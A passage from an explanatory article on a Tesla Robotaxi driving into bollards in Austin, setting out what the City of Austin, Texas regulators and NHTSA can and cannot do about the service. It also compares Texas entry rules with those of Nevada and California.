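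The two incidents may have little else in common. Cars often cross a sidewalk legitimately when they leave a parking lot, and a Cybercab that missed the lowered part of the kerb by a metre would drop off it the same way. That would be a much smaller error than mistaking a closed corner for part of the road. Nothing in the published description suggests that the Cybercab stopped for a barrier and then drove through it, which was the strangest part of the Model Y's behaviour.

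A person may also have been driving, as when a remote operator drove a Model Y over a kerb in July 2025. Loynds blames remote operators for some of Tesla's incidents but does not say clearly whether any of those incidents involved a Cybercab.

None of this shows that a Cybercab would handle the Austin corner better. It has the same kind of sensors as the Model Y, and two months without a reported repeat is weak evidence because the mistake may be rare. If a Cybercab got stuck behind those posts, its passenger could press Stop. The car would already be stationary, so pressing the button would help by calling Robotaxi Support, if someone answered before the car moved again.

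## Who can authorise, restrict or investigate the service?

The City of Austin, the State of Texas and NHTSA each had some power over the Robotaxi that hit the bollards, but none was likely to stop the service because of the crash. The press reports don't mention action by any of the three.

| Authority | Could do the next day | Could not do |
|---|---|---|
| City of Austin | Repair or strengthen the posts, have its police investigate and ticket Tesla, complain to the state | Suspend the service, cap the fleet or write its own rules for driverless cars |
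| Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) | Review a complaint and, if it found a serious danger, notify Tesla that it intended to suspend or restrict the service | Suspend Tesla at once for dangerous driving |
| NHTSA | Ask Tesla for video and logs, open an investigation | Issue a traffic ticket, or seek a recall before investigating |

### The city's police and its posts

*S.B. No. 2807*, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, provides that a city "may not impose a franchise or other regulation" on how automated cars operate. Austin therefore can't require a permit, limit the number of Robotaxis or ban them from a district where they have driven badly.

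The city still controls its streets. It could, for example, replace the plastic posts with a concrete kerb, which would also keep human drivers out of the triangle. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* says city police can enforce traffic law against driverless cars as they would against any other car. In early 2026 they investigated a collision between a pickup truck and a Waymo car carrying passengers, according to Audacy's *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes*.

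Austin can also try to persuade the state, and has won a small concession this way. According to TxDMV's *Chapter 220* (2025), the department responded to a comment from the city by adding an example to one of its detailed rules, showing the kind of change that an operator has to report. When a Waymo car later got in the way of an Austin ambulance responding to a mass shooting, the city still could not make its own rules to prevent a repeat.

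### Who would get the ticket?

Texas law treats the driving software as the car's operator while it is on, but any ticket goes to the company that holds the state authorisation. The passenger who filmed the crash from the front seat would therefore not be responsible for the early turn. An officer who saw the turn could have ticketed Tesla.

Remote driving complicates this because the law defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle and doesn't mention people who drive from elsewhere. If a Tesla employee had taken over from the software and steered the car through the posts, it is unclear whether the ticket should have gone to the company or the employee. Police would also need Tesla's records to find out whether an employee had been driving.

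After a collision in Texas, an automated car, or someone acting for it, must follow the same rules as other drivers. A driver who damages a roadside fixture must take reasonable steps to notify its owner. If the Robotaxi damaged the posts, Tesla probably had to tell the city, but nobody has reported whether it did.

### What Tesla declared to get its authorisation

The Austin service didn't need this authorisation for its first 11 months. The 2025 law introduced it, but TxDMV could enforce it only from 28 May 2026, 90 days after the last of the detailed rules took effect. EVMagz reported that the state listed Tesla Robotaxi, LLC as an authorised operator that day. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the new rules to incidents in which robotaxis had blocked emergency crews.

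An applicant has to acknowledge in writing that each of its cars:

- can obey Texas traffic law
- has a recording device
- has a driving system that complies with federal law, including the vehicle safety standards
- can bring itself to a stable stop if the driving system fails
- has the registration and title that Texas requires
- has enough liability insurance

The company must also certify that the state's Department of Public Safety has the company's plan for emergency crews. The plan must explain how to reach the company's support staff, how to tow the car and how to tell whether the software is driving. The authorisation is free and doesn't expire. A company that carries paying passengers in driverless cars without authorisation commits a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence.

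The same law treats a company that sells driverless rides through an app as a ride-hailing company, so it needs a separate permit from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. The law also exempts automated taxis from a rule that ride-hailing cars must have four doors, which removed one obstacle to using the two-door Cybercab.

TxDMV "shall approve" any application that meets the requirements. Officials verify the application, but the law doesn't require them to test the cars, look at the company's crash record or ask how it decided the cars were ready. Tesla's authorisation therefore shows that Tesla made the required declarations, not that Texas examined the cars and found them safe.

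Tesla's declaration on traffic law is also modest, because it covers only what the cars are *capable* of. The Austin car could almost certainly make a legal right turn, so one bad turn doesn't make the declaration false. The Next Web overlooked this authorisation when it wrote that Texas had no permitting regime comparable to Nevada's, although it was right that Texas is much easier to enter.

### When Texas can suspend the service

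TxDMV can suspend or restrict an operator on safety grounds only if it determines that a car is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, "serious bodily injury". Under Texas law, this is roughly an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or does lasting harm. Anyone can report a concern through an online complaint process that opened with the new rules, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). But the department warns that it is unlikely to act on cases that don't meet the injury standard.

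The bollard crash hurt nobody and probably falls well below the threshold for TxDMV to act. TxDMV would need evidence to argue that a car that drives into space reserved for pedestrians is likely to injure somebody eventually, and a single video clip is weak evidence.

Even a serious case could take weeks or months. TxDMV first has to give the company a reasonable period to correct the problem and explain the correction, which could be a software change. A company that does so keeps its authorisation. Otherwise the department issues a decision. The company then has 10 days to ask for a review, and the department has another 10 to complete it. The cars can keep running until the decision is final. If the company then asks for a hearing and the state doesn't hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the suspension ends automatically.

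TxDMV can act faster if a company fails to update its declarations within 30 days of a material change, because it can then suspend the authorisation immediately. If NHTSA concluded that the Cybercab didn't meet federal standards, for instance, Texas might be able to act sooner this way than by proving that the cars were likely to injure someone.

### NHTSA's questions about the Robotaxis

NHTSA can demand information, investigate possible safety defects and seek a recall, but it doesn't license taxi services. A recall of a driving system may only require a software update. A company that doesn't fully answer NHTSA's demands for information can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day.

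A defect investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation. The next stage is an engineering analysis, which Chakraborty (2026) described as a required step before NHTSA can pursue a recall. A company can choose to recall its cars sooner, as Waymo did after one of its cars hit a utility pole.

About six weeks before Robotaxi launched, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025). The agency asked whether Tesla would watch the cars in real time and how far remote staff could control them. It also asked whether Tesla had a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. NHTSA asked Tesla to name the people who decided the system was safe enough and to describe the thresholds for driving without real-time supervision.

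Those answers would help outsiders judge whether Tesla removed its monitors too early. But Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025) reported that, the day after the launch, Tesla claimed they were confidential. NHTSA contacted Tesla the same day about passengers' videos of cars driving erratically and possibly breaking traffic laws, according to Fortune (2025).

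The agency followed up on 1 July with the questions that Tesla later answered in private meetings. Bloomberg's *US Auto Safety Regulator Sought Tesla Robotaxi Ride Last Month* (2025) reported that the agency also wanted to visit Austin for a ride and to know the size of the fleet.

| Date | NHTSA's action | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2025 | Questions about the planned service | Tesla answered and claimed confidentiality |
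| 23 June 2025 | Contact about the first passengers' videos | More questions followed on 1 July |
| 1 July 2025 | Questions about the fleet and remote staff, and a request for a ride | Tesla answered; no public version |
| July 2026 | Warning to robotaxi companies about blocking emergency crews | NHTSA wanted changes by the end of the month |
| 3 September 2026 | Audit of the Cybercab's certification | Open; Tesla's October reply is confidential |
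| 9 October 2026 | Review of the petition about speeding in school zones | No decision by 13 October |

KLVI AM 560's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports the July 2026 warning. In August 2025, according to PBS, NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had reported some crashes late, but that inquiry was not specifically about Robotaxi.

Of the formal defect cases in the table, only the school-zone review concerns how the Robotaxis drive, and it is not yet a full defect investigation. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that NHTSA had not yet decided whether to grant the request for one. Such decisions can take years. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026) reported that the agency had just rejected a March 2023 petition about Tesla's pedals.

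The bollard crash alone would probably not have prompted an investigation. NHTSA had closed its inquiry into Tesla's parking-lot collisions with gates and bollards a few months earlier because the incidents were rare and minor. Several similar crashes, or one with a pedestrian in the triangle, would make a much stronger case for an investigation.

### Investigations of customers' cars

NHTSA has also opened two large investigations of FSD in cars that Tesla sells to the public. Those cars have a supervising driver, so neither investigation covers the Robotaxi service.

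One investigation concerns poor visibility. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect that conditions such as glare or dust had impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only just before the crash. Tesla judged that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

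In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal company document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had stopped using radar in its cars and switched to cameras alone. Its answers were due on 12 August, five days before the bollard video appeared.

The other investigation concerns traffic violations. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cited 62 complaints, plus media and crash reports, about cars that ran red lights, entered opposing lanes or used the wrong lane at an intersection. Audacy described the investigation as still under way in early 2026.

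These cases matter for Robotaxi because Tesla developed its driving system from customers' FSD, as NHTSA noted in its May 2025 letter. A weakness in the cameras or shared software may also affect the taxis, which have no driver to correct mistakes. The traffic-violation case is closer to the bollard crash, since the Robotaxi also seems to have misread the lanes at an intersection.

The findings don't transfer directly to Robotaxis, however. Both investigations are partly about whether FSD warns the driver in time, but a Robotaxi has no driver to warn and must slow down or stop by itself. Tesla may also have corrected some of the faults in the software that its taxis use.

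A recall of customers' FSD might not cover the taxis either. The visibility request is limited to the "Beta" and "Supervised" versions. The traffic-violation request covers every version, but only in cars made for sale or lease, and it isn't clear whether that includes Model Ys Tesla kept for its own fleet.

### Nevada and California

Tesla asked Nevada to allow 5,000 vehicles, and the state approved 10, according to The Next Web. Texas has no such cap, and by Hale's count Tesla had registered more than 1,000 Cybercabs there by late November. A cap limits the harm a software fault can do because fewer cars would have it, but it doesn't make any single car safer.

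In California, companies need a separate permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles for each stage, from testing with a safety driver to testing without one to commercial deployment. They also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry the public in driverless cars. Tesla's Bay Area service kept an employee in the driver's seat while the company removed its monitors in Austin. Texas has no such sequence of testing permits. A company there needs the ride-hailing permit and TxDMV's authorisation, which doesn't limit the size of its fleet.

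### Should companies have to prove safety first?

Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, favours "balancing innovation with safety oversight". When NHTSA announced the Cybercab audit, it also promised to remove "unnecessary barriers" from its standards. Under this approach, companies certify their own cars and regulators intervene when something appears wrong.

Regulators have a good practical reason to allow driverless cars on the road before a company has proved them safe. Serious crashes are rare, so a company may need to drive many millions of miles to show that its cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. If regulators demanded that proof first, they could keep a safe system off the road for years. But this is a better reason to let a company start with a few cars than to let it add hundreds a month.

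Senator Edward Markey wants regulators to be more sceptical of Tesla's evidence. In a letter to Morrison on 16 June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) described "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data. The letter also quoted a former Tesla worker who had labelled driving videos and would refuse to ride in a Robotaxi. Such workers may see an unusual number of failures, so their accounts can't show how common failures are. The statistical criticism matters more for entry rules, because Texas relies on the company's own declarations. If a company's safety figures are unreliable, regulators have good reason to check its evidence before the company carries passengers.

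The exemption process that Zoox used is already a form of advance review under federal law. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thought the Cybercab audit was a sign that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla" (Bode, 2026, *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

*Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reported that Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. They may therefore be open to both sides' arguments.

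Advance testing could easily have missed the Austin mistake, which may be rare or specific to a few corners. Light entry rules can work if regulators respond to such mistakes before someone gets hurt. Austin has no power to restrict the service, and Texas is unlikely to act without a risk of serious injury, so responding to a pattern of minor errors would mostly fall to NHTSA.
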